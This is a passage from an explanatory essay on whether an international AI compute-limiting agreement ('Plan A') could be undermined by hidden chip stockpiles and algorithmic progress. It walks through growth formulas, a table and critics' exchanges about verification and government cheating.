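Hidden capacity shrinks only if (1 − f) × g is less than 1, where f is the share of chips that fail each year and g is the factor by which algorithms improve each year. If 8% of chips fail each year, capacity shrinks only if algorithms improve by less than 9% a year. If a third fail, the limit is 50%. If algorithms improve threefold each year, then after five years 500,000 hidden H100e could do as much as 80 million could have done with the original algorithms, with 8% failing each year, or 16 million with a third failing.

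Plan A is meant to prevent this by slowing algorithm research and getting most of its progress from additional chips in monitored data centres. The team reasons that a hidden project could copy a published algorithm but would find it much harder to get more chips. In one reply, a team member imagines a hidden project improving its algorithms by a factor of 10 to 100 between 2030 and 2040, in a world that has otherwise shut down AI development. The table applies that improvement to an initial 500,000 H100e over ten years.

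| Chips that fail each year | Algorithms improve 10 times | Algorithms improve 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 2.2 million H100e | 22 million H100e |
| One third | 87,000 H100e | 870,000 H100e |

The hidden project becomes weaker only in the case with many failures and slow progress. These two rates matter so much that an agreement would need to monitor them as closely as the number of chips. Another reader suggested treating gains in algorithmic efficiency as the plan's main warning sign.

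The formula may overstate what a small project can gain, because many algorithmic improvements help only with a lot of computing power. One commenter on the scenario estimated that this is true of about 90% of algorithmic progress. A project with few chips would also have less computing power for experiments that could produce new algorithms.

Critics think Plan A does too little to slow algorithmic progress. One argued that researchers will probably discover a much more efficient way for AI to learn, and that the plan should punish people who spread such knowledge. The team answered that the plan already includes significant measures to slow algorithmic progress, and that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks. It also expects companies to invest less in algorithms if they have to publish the results. But in a podcast interview quoted by another commenter,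 Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the scenario, accepted that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation because transparency alone might not be enough.

Alexander acknowledges that better chips and algorithms limit how long such a deal can last. Once someone can train a dangerous AI on the kind of hardware universities own, countries that don't trust each other can no longer verify an agreement. Alexander expects this to take decades. If the computation needed for a given result kept falling by a factor of about three each year, it would fall by a factor of about 59,000 in ten years, so the estimate of decades depends heavily on the plan slowing research.

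### Would a government take the risk?

The probability p depends on what governments could gain by cheating. According to the scenario, a hidden project would have less than a 10% chance of success, so starting one would not be worthwhile. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that slowing America down could be a goal in itself. China might then gain by signing the deal and running a hidden project even if the project failed. This objection is reasonable but leaves out what China would lose if inspectors found the project.

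Another critic expected neither government to try, because any government willing to sign such a deal would be afraid of AI. The critic also put the chance that spies would uncover a hidden project above 70%. Over ten years, a 70% chance corresponds to an h of about 11%. Another commenter replied that fear would only lead governments to agree on a lower limit, and that each would still gain an advantage by secretly exceeding it. The critic answered that countries sometimes keep their commitments even when cheating would benefit them. Neither offered evidence that settles the question, so a cautious government would have to plan for a fairly high p.

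The same critic preferred to dismantle chip factories and destroy many existing chips. That would make a hidden project harder to supply, but it would also make any surviving hidden chips more important. The team replied that 100,000 hidden GPUs would give their owner little strategic advantage in Plan A, where everyone else has large amounts of computing capacity and advanced AI, but might give a real advantage in a world where others had neither. The critic responded that such a project would still need to build robots, weapons or more chips to gain power, and that other countries would notice this and could bomb the project.

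Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, focuses more on the risk from chips that everyone knows about. Under Plan A, companies and countries accumulate huge amounts of computing capacity, and researchers publish algorithms that regulators consider too dangerous to use. Davidson argues that a single project that secretly broke the rules could combine the two and have superintelligence within a week. Years without a hidden project would not protect against this, and a search with a 20% chance of finding a project over a year has only about a 0.4% chance of finding it in any given week. Inspectors in declared data centres might notice much sooner, but the agreement would depend on how quickly they could react.

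The deal might not last long enough for quiet years to build confidence. In the discussion of *Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A*, the team member estimates a roughly 50% chance that it will collapse or seriously weaken by 2040, five times the estimated chance of a successful hidden project. If inspectors had to leave, h would fall sharply and confidence would almost stop growing. Earlier quiet years would still be evidence about the past, but s would probably rise, because governments would have more reason to start new projects and less fear of discovery.
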